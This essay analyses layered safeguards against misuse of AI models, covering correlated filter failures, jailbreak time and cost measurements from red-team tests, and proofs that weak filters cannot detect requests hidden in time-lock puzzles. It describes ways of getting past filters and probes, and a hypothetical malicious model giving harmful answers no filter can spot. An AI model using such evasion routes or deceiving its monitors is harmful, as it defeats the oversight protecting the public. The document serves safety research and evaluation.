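Quick repair keeps leaks under control only if there aren't too many of them. Developers keep the number down mainly through defence in depth, which means stacking several imperfect safeguards so that an attack has to beat all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. A filter adds a lot of protection if it catches most of what the model's training lets through, but only cost and false positives if it misses the same requests.

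Layers fail independently when the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail. In that case, the share of attacks that beat all *k* layers is the product of their separate miss rates:

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*_k.

This product shrinks quickly as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the extreme example of ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten, which would all fail together one time in ten billion. *CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for government chatbots, relies on the same multiplication. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth".

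### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a model's training misses 1 in 100 harmful requests and each of two filters misses 1 in 20. If the failures are independent, 1 in 40,000 harmful requests gets through (1/100 × 1/20 × 1/20).

Now suppose the requests that get past the training are unusually well disguised, so each filter has only an even chance of catching them. Then 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/400 of harmful requests get through, a hundred times as many as if the layers failed independently. Each filter could still miss only 1 in 20 of all harmful requests, so testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference.

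An attacker can also try again. Putting each system's miss rate into the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives these chances of at least one success:

| Attempts | Layers fail independently (1 in 40,000) | Layers fail together (1 in 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 400 | 1% | 63% |
| 40,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

Neither system would hold out against someone with 40,000 attempts, so the small miss rates are useful only if something limits the number of tries. Suppose the developer bans every account after 20 attempts. An attacker would need about 1,390 accounts for an even chance of one success if the layers fail independently, but only 14 if they fail together. If each account required the $500 deposit that Gleave suggested, the attacker would lose about $690,000 in the first case and $7,000 in the second.

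### Limits on attempts as a layer

Account bans and rate limits can stop an attack that every filter would miss, because they respond to a user's behaviour over time rather than the content of one message. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) gives a small example in which a limit on requests from each internet address, meant to prevent excessive use, also cut off a multi-step attempt to extract sensitive information before it could succeed. Another attack, which was automated and could beat leading companies' filters, set off many flags along the way. The UK AI Security Institute has since recommended monitoring traffic in batches as well as one exchange at a time.

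These limits work only if the developer can recognise a returning user, so *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger identity or payment checks. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring bans separately from filters, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In their main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever it would have banned them. To work out how much time to add, a second team tries to get around the identity checks.

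Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. Another language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. By that measure, none of the requests succeeded in the basic test, but half did when the researchers asked each one 100 times. If every request had the same chance of success, it would be about 0.7% per attempt. More likely, some requests were fairly easy and others would have failed no matter how often they were repeated.

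These differences make an average misleading. If 1 request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1% no matter how many times each request is tried. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets the chance of success vary between requests.

### Why safeguards miss the same things

Two filters trained on the same examples will probably have the same gaps. If the developer's written list of dangers omits a subject, every filter built from that list may miss it. Filters built on the same base model can also inherit its weaknesses, such as poor performance in some languages.

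Buying filters from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer, especially if they shared characteristics or were more accurate. On one set of questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between the models.

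Some harmful requests are simply hard to recognise, which can make even unrelated safeguards fail together. A little of this overlap goes a long way. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for the share of inputs that two layers both miss:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. Two filters that each miss 1 input in 20 would both miss 0.25% if their failures were unrelated. With a modest correlation of 0.3, they would both miss 1.7%, nearly seven times as much. Still, the second filter is useful as long as it blocks something that the first one lets through.

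Safeguards are more likely to fail separately if they examine different evidence. A disguised request may produce an openly harmful answer, so an output filter can catch what an input filter missed. Timm and colleagues recommend independent input and output filters for this reason, but warn against relying on them alone, since attackers can often disguise text. They expect probes to be harder to bypass in many cases, because a probe uses the model's internal representation of what it is writing. They make a similar case for monitoring the model's private reasoning, because developers don't have to train it to follow the user's style instructions.

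A probe's dependence on the model could also be a weakness, because an attack that confuses the model may confuse the probe too. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, one probe blocked 89% of plainly harmful prompts but none of the prompts that an automated attack had optimised. That probe was much simpler than the ones Anthropic uses, so the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't show how common it is in commercial products.

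### What tests of combined safeguards found

The most relevant comparison is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which Anthropic researchers tested pairs of classifiers on recorded red-teaming exchanges. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that no pair could do better by refusing more. They combined each pair's scores in a weighted average, so two moderately high scores can be enough to block an exchange.

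A probe combined with a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. This combination also did better than a pair of text classifiers that needed more computing power. The probe and both text classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, but the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the other text classifier's scores were. The probe, which reads the model's activations, evidently picks up some signs of danger that the text classifiers miss.

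The size of the benefit is less certain because the researchers chose each pair's weights using the same exchanges they scored it on, although equal weights were close to the best choice for the winning pair. The test also used recorded attacks, so nobody was trying to beat the combination.

Anthropic's final system uses a probe and a text classifier in a cascade, where the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags. The miss rates therefore roughly add, instead of multiplying as they do in a stack. If the first stage misses 1 attack in 100 and the second passes 1 in 20 of those it receives, the cascade misses about 6 in 100. An oversensitive first stage reduces these misses, but the cascade still counts as one layer when multiplying miss rates across layers.

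Google's results also suggest that probes and language models have different weaknesses. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the chosen probe missed 2.4% of cyberattack requests disguised with known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. For attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and Gemini missed 13.5%. These are averages for whole categories, so they don't show how often both missed the same prompt.

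In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured such overlaps directly for harmful actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one Claude model missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two Claude models that each missed 10.5% had more overlap, with both missing 5.2% of the actions when independent failures would have produced 1.1%.

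Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the share that all the layers miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. By this measure, the two Claude models together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules combined with one model to about 2. Pairing judges from different companies helped little.

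A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the other layers. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Yang warns against concluding that fixed rules are enough. They missed 53% of harmful actions in an unfamiliar set, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them all. The results were consistent with rules and judges failing independently, but did not establish that they do.

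The evidence on commercial filters is older and thinner. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, Unit 42, compared three cloud platforms before March 2025, using the same model and 123 jailbreak prompts on each. With the input filters off, the model's training stopped 109 prompts. The platforms' output filters caught 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14, leaving 5, 1 and 6 harmful answers, respectively.

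Unit 42 lists 51 prompts that the weakest of the three platforms' input filters missed, five of which led to harmful answers. The other two input filters missed 11 and nine prompts, none of which led to harmful answers. Input and output filters therefore compensated for each other's misses on two platforms, but apparently not on the third. Prompts of a similar style accounted for most of the misses at both stages, which suggests a shared weakness, but there were too few failures to measure how strong it was.

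### The comparison with aircraft engines

Timm and colleagues compare layered safeguards to an aircraft that can land safely after one engine fails. Both engines can also fail together, for example because of contaminated fuel or a flock of birds. But engineers can study past failures and separate the systems that might share a fault. Bird strikes are also accidental, whereas someone attacking a language model can look for a way past all its safeguards.

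Attackers look for faults that the layers share. Alotaibi and Ahmed draw on earlier research on redundant systems, which treats the adversary as the common cause of failure. If several classifiers rely on the same property of a text, an attacker who learns to disguise that property can beat them all with little more effort than it takes to beat one.

This changes the meaning of a figure such as 1 in 40,000. For engines, it would describe a small risk on each flight, but for safeguards it could mean that one method in 40,000 works nearly every time. Once an attacker finds that method, a ban after 20 attempts comes too late. The engine comparison is therefore reasonable for users who come across harmful output by accident. Against a determined attacker, layers mainly increase the time needed to find a working method.

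Layering could help more than separate tests suggest, because one prompt has to get past every safeguard at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this by attacking six safeguards around Vicuna-7B, first separately and then together. In the separate attacks, 47% of harmful requests got past all six. When the attack targeted the combined system, 57% succeeded, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard. Several of the six had blocked almost nothing, so the system had fewer than six effective layers.

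Adding a much stronger safeguard, a separate model that checked prompts and answers, reduced the attack's success rate to 2%. That model alone had held it to 3%, so the other six safeguards contributed very little. But it let through 19% under a different kind of attack. Developers can't know in advance which kind they will face, so they have good reason to have a second strong layer.

The models and most of the safeguards in the experiment were far weaker than those in current products, so the percentages don't apply to those products. But the experiment shows why a developer needs to test the assembled system, including how often it refuses harmless requests. With any one safeguard, the system refused at most 39% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, but with all seven it refused 83%.

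## Is attack or defence gaining?

Layers of defence mainly slow attackers down, so one way to tell whether defenders are gaining is to measure whether skilled people are taking longer to get past a complete system.

### How long experts need

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute pose as attackers and record how long they take. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, and the answers they got were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But the effort involved had grown. An expert needed ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from one leading model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get it from another released six months later.

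This comparison covers only two models, and part of the difference arose because the earlier model's developer had not blocked a publicly known method of attack. The experts used that method on the earlier model but had to invent a new one for the later model. If the developer had blocked the public method, breaking the earlier model would have taken longer than ten minutes and the ratio would have been smaller.

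The ratio could also be too small, because the experts were improving as well. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, says in his talk that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. With the skills it had six months earlier, the team might have needed much longer to break the later model. Davies calls the time a "pretty rough metric", and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

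The institute's results from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with its strongest safeguards so far, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for the model in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

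GPT-5.6 did no better before its launch. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those particular attacks, but the institute expected more red teaming to find similar ones.

These results can't be read as a direct continuation of the 2025 trend, which was about biology. For one model that year, Davies put the time for harmful requests outside biology at about ten minutes, so six hours for cyberattacks may be a real improvement. But nothing in the 2026 results suggests that experts now need weeks.

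Attackers also benefit as jailbreaks do less damage to a model's competence. Jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 less competent, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks fit that pattern, since the jailbroken model appeared to do as well as before on public tests of hacking skill.

The other is automation. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a computer does the searching, hours of expert work become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. Developers can also run the same kind of search on their own models and fix what they find.

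### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures robustness in dollars. For the July 2026 tests, FAR.AI's researchers assembled 1,500 attacks from the techniques in their Minimal Standard. Software combined techniques at random to make 1,000 of the attacks, and one experienced red-teamer made the other 500 from techniques that tend to work.

They also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests were openly malicious. The other half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed them.

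Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers eliminated attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The survivors faced all 72 requests, and an attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them. Timm and colleagues report these totals for attacks that were universal in at least one domain:

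| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert-guided attacks (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made attacks much more effective. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in some domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert did not find new kinds of weakness. The expert's attacks tended to work best on the models and domains where random attacks also worked best, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of success rates.

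A language model graded the answers strictly. Compared with human labels on 600 examples, it counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If these error rates held throughout, an attack that scored 75% would have worked on about 98% of requests. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Strict grading is less likely to explain the zeros, because people found no successes, after a second review, among 200 random attempts on the earlier models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

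The averages of $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an even lower figure, $24, for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten copies of the same idea are harder to find than ten different ideas. The technical report therefore includes a second estimate, which is roughly

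cost = price per attempt × attacks tried × attempts per attack.

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about 100 requests to confirm they are reliable. A correction raises the estimate when the successful attacks closely resemble one another. The median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the check on eight requests, these costs rise to $925 and about $3,300. The dollar amounts depend on the assumptions, but the models ranked in the same order under all the assumptions FAR.AI tried.

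The $14,000 figure had to be calculated differently, because there were no successes to divide by. Under a standard statistical rule, if *N* independent tries all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*N*, so an attacker would need at least *N*/3 tries on average. For 1,000 random attacks, that means a success rate below about 0.3% and an average of at least 333 attacks per success. The resulting minimum depends as much on the size of the test as on the model, since a longer run of failures would have given a higher figure. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,000 minimum for biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them either.

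More importantly, the minimum applies only to attackers who use FAR.AI's methods. FAR.AI did not test adaptive attacks such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, although the researchers say that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models.

GPT-5.5 shows how much this omission could matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model, although the UK institute had developed one in six hours. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $3,000. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's safeguard updates had blocked the institute's method by the time FAR.AI ran its tests at the end of June. The same explanation could apply to GPT-5.6, which the institute attacked before launch and FAR.AI attacked afterwards.

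### Why tests reach different verdicts

Two days before FAR.AI published its results, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the networking company Cisco had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. No model resisted completely, and success rates reached 88%. FAR.AI, by contrast, did not find a universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models it tested.

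Both findings can be correct. "Information about biological weapons" could cover much that FAR.AI would not have counted, since its graders looked for specific, usable guidance on the exact request. FAR.AI also required the same attack to work on three quarters of 72 requests, whereas someone in a conversation can change their approach after every reply. The 88% figure is the highest rate Cisco reached, so it may describe the weakest model or the best attack.

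Refusal rates and success rates do not measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it got were accurate. The UK institute warns that its 40-fold figure does not measure whether a novice could use the information.

Public contests use more attackers and a looser definition of success. In a 12-day contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times. About 97% of attempts failed, so the results can fairly be used to defend the safeguards or to criticise them. Success rates also varied widely between models. The rate per attempt was 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about one participant in four broke any safeguards.

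The main differences between these tests are as follows:

| Test | Attackers | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5.5 | Experts who could adapt | One method that works across malicious cyber requests | Found after six hours |
| FAR.AI leaderboard | 1,500 attacks, fixed in advance | One attack that works on at least 75% of requests in a domain | None for two models, hundreds for the other two |
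| Cisco | Researchers, within five turns | Information about biological weapons | Success rates of up to 88% |
| Gray Swan contest | 4,508 members of the public | A single break | 2.8% of attempts |

Test results also depend on whether the tester attacks a model alone or a model with filters. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, because an attacker could do the same. A model could pass all the other tests by refusing everything. The Artificial Analysis index accounts for this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

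Test results can also go out of date while a model keeps the same name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless questions to the most dangerous topics. The same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models' results barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering about 57%.

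A shared severity scale, such as the one Ferreira reported on in November, would make it easier to compare what different jailbreaks unlock, but it would not make the tests themselves comparable. Finding out whether attack or defence is gaining requires repeating the same test on successive models, which few people have done. The institute's 40-fold figure comes from a single such comparison. FAR.AI ran its attacks on an older model from three of the four companies, but the Claude and GPT models scored zero both times, so the test could not show any improvement. With Grok, random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks on the newer model than the older one.

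Gray Swan's benchmarks suggest that the differences between companies have lasted. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, about four times as high. The two companies were also far apart in July, but the tests are too different to tell whether the gap has narrowed.

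The evidence suggests that defence has made limited progress. Companies that invested in safeguards have become better at stopping attackers who rely on known methods. Expert teams still get through, but it now takes them hours instead of minutes.

### Does robustness come from capability or effort?

If models became harder to jailbreak just by becoming more intelligent, defenders would gain without extra effort. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) describes an early test of this idea. FAR.AI trained models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters on simple classification tasks, such as separating spam from legitimate email, and then attacked them. On the spam task, the attack success rate fell from about 90% to 10%, but only after a nearly thousandfold increase in model size. Some other tasks showed little improvement.

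Training the models on examples of attacks worked better. When the researchers doubled the computing power used for this training, an attacker needed about twice as much to achieve the same success rate. But the defender was already using orders of magnitude more than the attacker, and Gleave concluded that the balance was "still very offense dominated". He has since become more hopeful, as he told The Cognitive Revolution.

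The UK institute's data support the same conclusion. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks collected in a public contest. More capable models were slightly harder to break, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies contrasts this small effect with the 40-fold difference in expert time, which he attributes to companies' investment in separate classifiers and additional training.

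Greater capability can even help an attacker. The institute points out that a strong model may understand a disguised request that the weaker model guarding it does not. A developer that improves the main model but not its filters could therefore make its product less secure.

Individual models support the view that effort matters most. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was capable enough for FAR.AI to use it to write and refine test requests, yet Struppek and colleagues found its safeguards almost useless. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI, which does invest in safeguards. An early version of the model refused requests in a test about evading screening when its full safeguards were on, but rarely did so with the separate biology classifiers switched off. An early version of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done better. SecureBio reported the problem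 on October 30, and by November 6 OpenAI had supplied a version that refused every request.

### A study in which capability matters a great deal

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Davies. The researchers tested 22 language models as attackers against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. The targets ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. The researchers first removed the attackers' training to refuse, since many would otherwise have declined to take part. Each attacker then used published methods that imitate human red-teamers and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

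The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam that covers many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Models with higher scores were also harder to attack. After the researchers excluded four exceptions, a curve based on the target's score fitted the highest success rate against each target well, with an R² of 0.83.

What mattered most was the capability gap, meaning the attacker's capability minus the target's. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted an equation of the form

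log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × gap,

where *p* is the attack success rate, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit that target's results. (They transformed the exam scores in the same way as *p* before comparing them.) The equation describes an S-shaped curve. If the target improves in equal steps, each of which lowers the left-hand side by one, a success rate of 73% falls to 50%, then 27%, then 12%. An attacker therefore does well against targets at or below its own level and quickly loses its advantage against stronger ones.

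Human attackers do not improve with each new generation of models, so the researchers assumed a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 for them and predicted that human red teaming would become steadily less effective. AI attackers, however, can improve as fast as their targets. A model's scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted its success as an attacker better than its scores in science and mathematics did, which may mean that persuasion is an important part of the skill.

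### Whether the two findings conflict

The two results conflict less than their R² values suggest. Panfilov and colleagues included very weak models, which makes capability look more important, whereas the institute's report is about frontier systems. Similarly, height is a good guide to basketball ability in the general population but a poor one among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall. The attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study were also weaker than many of the targets. The best attacker scored about 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, so a strong target could defeat it through better understanding alone. The institute used attacks that skilled people had devised.

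The study's four exceptions directly support Davies. They were early Llama models that resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety tuning. Later Llama models were more capable but did not keep this advantage. Safety work can apparently make a model much harder to break than others of equal capability, and a developer can lose that benefit by neglecting this work in the next version.

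It is disputed whether human attackers will become less effective. In 2026 the institute's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks within hours, which is hard to reconcile with a rapid decline. But the prediction may be right about less skilled people, who are a large majority of potential attackers. Three quarters of the participants in Gray Swan's November contest failed to break any model, although nobody has shown that this share is rising. Exam scores are also a poor measure of jailbreaking skill, and the ability of experts who use AI tools is no longer fixed.

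If AI does more of the attacking, much will depend on who has access to the best models. Before releasing a new model, a developer can test it by having it attack itself, so that attacker and target are equally capable. Outsiders need an attacking model that will comply, which usually means an open-weight one. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones, and the gap had been narrowing. A newly released closed model would therefore have a modest advantage over automated attackers, but would lose it within months if its developer didn't update the safeguards.

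The institute does not expect even well-maintained safeguards to hold back a dangerous ability forever, because models with any given ability quickly become cheaper to build and some developers will protect their models badly. It hopes that strong safeguards on the leading models will create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about an ability but few attackers can use it. By that standard, an increase from minutes to hours helps only if it delays attackers long enough for defenders to prepare.

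## Can a filter tell harmful requests from harmless ones?

Filters can slow attackers down only if they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves that this is impossible under some conditions. The ICLR website also lists the paper as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. In practice, a bigger obstacle is probably that the wording of a request often doesn't show what the person wants the answer for.

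### A request the filter has no time to read

The first proof concerns an input filter with much less computing power than the model it guards. Most real filters are like this, because checking every message with a second large model would be slow and expensive. While training the filter, its developer may send the model any number of test prompts, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. The filter must also let nearly all harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

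The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message "to the future". Anyone can open such a puzzle, but only after a set amount of computation. In the original version, the solver takes a number *x*, squares it, divides by a very large number *N* and keeps the remainder. The solver then does the same to the result, *t* times in all, and ends up with

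*x*^(2^*t*) mod *N*.

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed up the work. The person who sets the puzzle makes *N* by multiplying two secret prime numbers, and knowing the primes gives a shortcut, so they can quickly set a puzzle that is slow for others to solve. Cryptographers assume, without proof, that nobody else can find a shortcut, just as they assume that the problems behind most encryption are hard. Ball and colleagues also assume that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, and with them they can make a puzzle look like random noise.

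A program that generates innocent prompts has to choose at random among many ways to phrase them. In the proof, a puzzle containing a harmful request replaces those random choices, and the resulting prompt looks like any other innocent prompt. A model with enough time can recover the hidden request and follow it, while a filter with much less time can't solve the puzzle or even detect it.

The filter must therefore treat both kinds of prompt almost identically. If it accepts 99.95% of innocent prompts, it also accepts about 99.95% of the disguised ones. Training it on more examples wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't have time to find a difference between the two kinds.

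A filter could instead rewrite every prompt to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues show that this can also fail, using an argument about watermarks, hidden patterns that identify a text as a model's work. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can too.

### When the answer looks harmless too

An output filter has more information, since it receives the answer as well as the prompt. Disguising a question achieves little if the answer is obviously a bomb recipe. The second theorem is therefore about answers whose harm is hard to recognise. It assumes that harm is measured by an answer's long-term effects in the world, and that working these out takes far more computation than the model or the filter can do. A malicious model could then give harmful answers that no efficient filter could tell from safe ones, even if the filter had more computing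 time than the model. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client to cut costs.

They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to determine. Harm is much easier to determine in instructions for making a known chemical weapon than in the business plan. The second theorem is therefore only a weak argument against the weapons filters that developers use today, but a stronger one against relying on filters to check future systems' plans when people can't evaluate those plans themselves.

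The researchers conclude from these results that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that a government auditing a model should be able to examine its weights. In the abstract on the conference website, they conclude more broadly that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". In other words, a developer can't build a very capable model that follows any request and rely on a weaker program to decide which requests are acceptable.

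### How far the proofs reach

The first theorem proves that some model exists that no weak filter can guard, but not that Claude or Gemini is such a model. The model in the proof has a special mode in which it solves puzzles and follows the instructions hidden in them. Ball and colleagues concede that this may seem contrived, but reply that someone who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model is like. This is a good argument for a regulator, but it carries less weight for a developer that trains both the model and the filter and can test them together.

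The paper also includes small experiments with two public filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. The researchers sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to models that others had altered to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts, and ShieldGemma let through 79%. The researchers then had the filters check the answers too. Depending on the model, 20% to 23% of the 1,097 prompts passed both of Llama Guard's checks, and 66% to 71% passed both of ShieldGemma's. When the researchers disguised the prompts in ways the model could decode, the share that passed Llama Guard's input check rose to between 66% and 88%.

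These filters have eight billion and two billion parameters, and the disguises were far simpler than a time-lock puzzle, so a stronger filter could have decoded them. The experiments show that a filter can be too weak for the model behind it, a problem developers can address in practice by using a stronger one. Disguised prompts in real attacks also tend to look strange, unlike those in the proof, so a developer can block text that its filter can't decode.

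Probes read the model's activations, so they fall outside the paper's definition of an external filter. A model has to recover a hidden request before it can follow it, and the recovered request should leave traces in the activations. A probe can look for those traces without having to recover the request again. The trade publication SC Media reports that Fable 5's safeguards use a probe as the first stage of a cascade. But if the second-stage classifier reads only the text, it might clear a disguised request that the probe had correctly flagged.

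The proof also doesn't cover alignment training, because training changes the model's weights. But a safeguard that the theorem doesn't cover may still fail for other reasons. Google's probe, for instance, missed many prompts that a model had rewritten to avoid detection without using cryptography.

### What the wording leaves out

A filter with unlimited computing power would still lack some of the information it needs. If two people with opposite aims send the same question, a filter that reads only the question has to treat them alike. At best it can estimate how many of the people who ask that question mean harm.

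Some of the most useful work in biology involves dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the germ they want to protect people from. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Someone who wants to misuse a model can exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

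The same difficulty is clearer in cybersecurity. In a penetration test, a company pays experts to imitate criminals and break into its systems. According to Anthropic, the difference between the two is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Users can say in the prompt that they are authorised, but a criminal could falsely claim the same.

A harmless instruction can also come with harmful material attached. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages and nine everyday tasks, such as translating, summarising or extending a text. When asked to translate, the models gave harmful responses to 51% of the passages on average. Results differed greatly between models. Qwen3 gave a harmful response in an average of about four of the nine tasks per passage, and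 Llama 3 in about 0.2. Telling the models to check the material for safety first substantially reduced harmful responses.

External filters did not reliably catch this material. When Chu and colleagues mixed it with longer harmless text, the detection rates of four filters fell by at least 25 percentage points. The harm a translation does is debatable, since the user already has the original, and a historian or content moderator may have a good reason to want one. Extending a harmful text is more worrying because the model may add knowledge that the user lacks.

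An attacker can also split a harmful project into parts that look harmless on their own. A fraudster might ask for a polite payment reminder in one conversation and a translation of it in another. Each request gives a filter only a weak signal, but the signals add up. Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 is working on a harmful project with ten parts, and that such users are twice as likely as other people to ask for each part. A request for one part raises the odds that the user is working on the project to about 1 in 50,000. If the signals are independent, requests for all ten multiply the original odds by 2^10, or 1,024, which brings them to about 1 in 100. That would justify a closer look at the account, but not a ban.

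To combine the signals, somebody has to keep a record of past requests, and businesses with confidential data object to this. Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the records in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the customer also does any human review by default. This protects confidential work, but it offers less protection if the customer misuses the model. No developer alone can reconstruct a project whose parts were sent to several developers.

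### Four categories of request

Anthropic has published the rules behind Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, which show how a developer can draw lines without knowing who is asking. In July 2026, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Malware, ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
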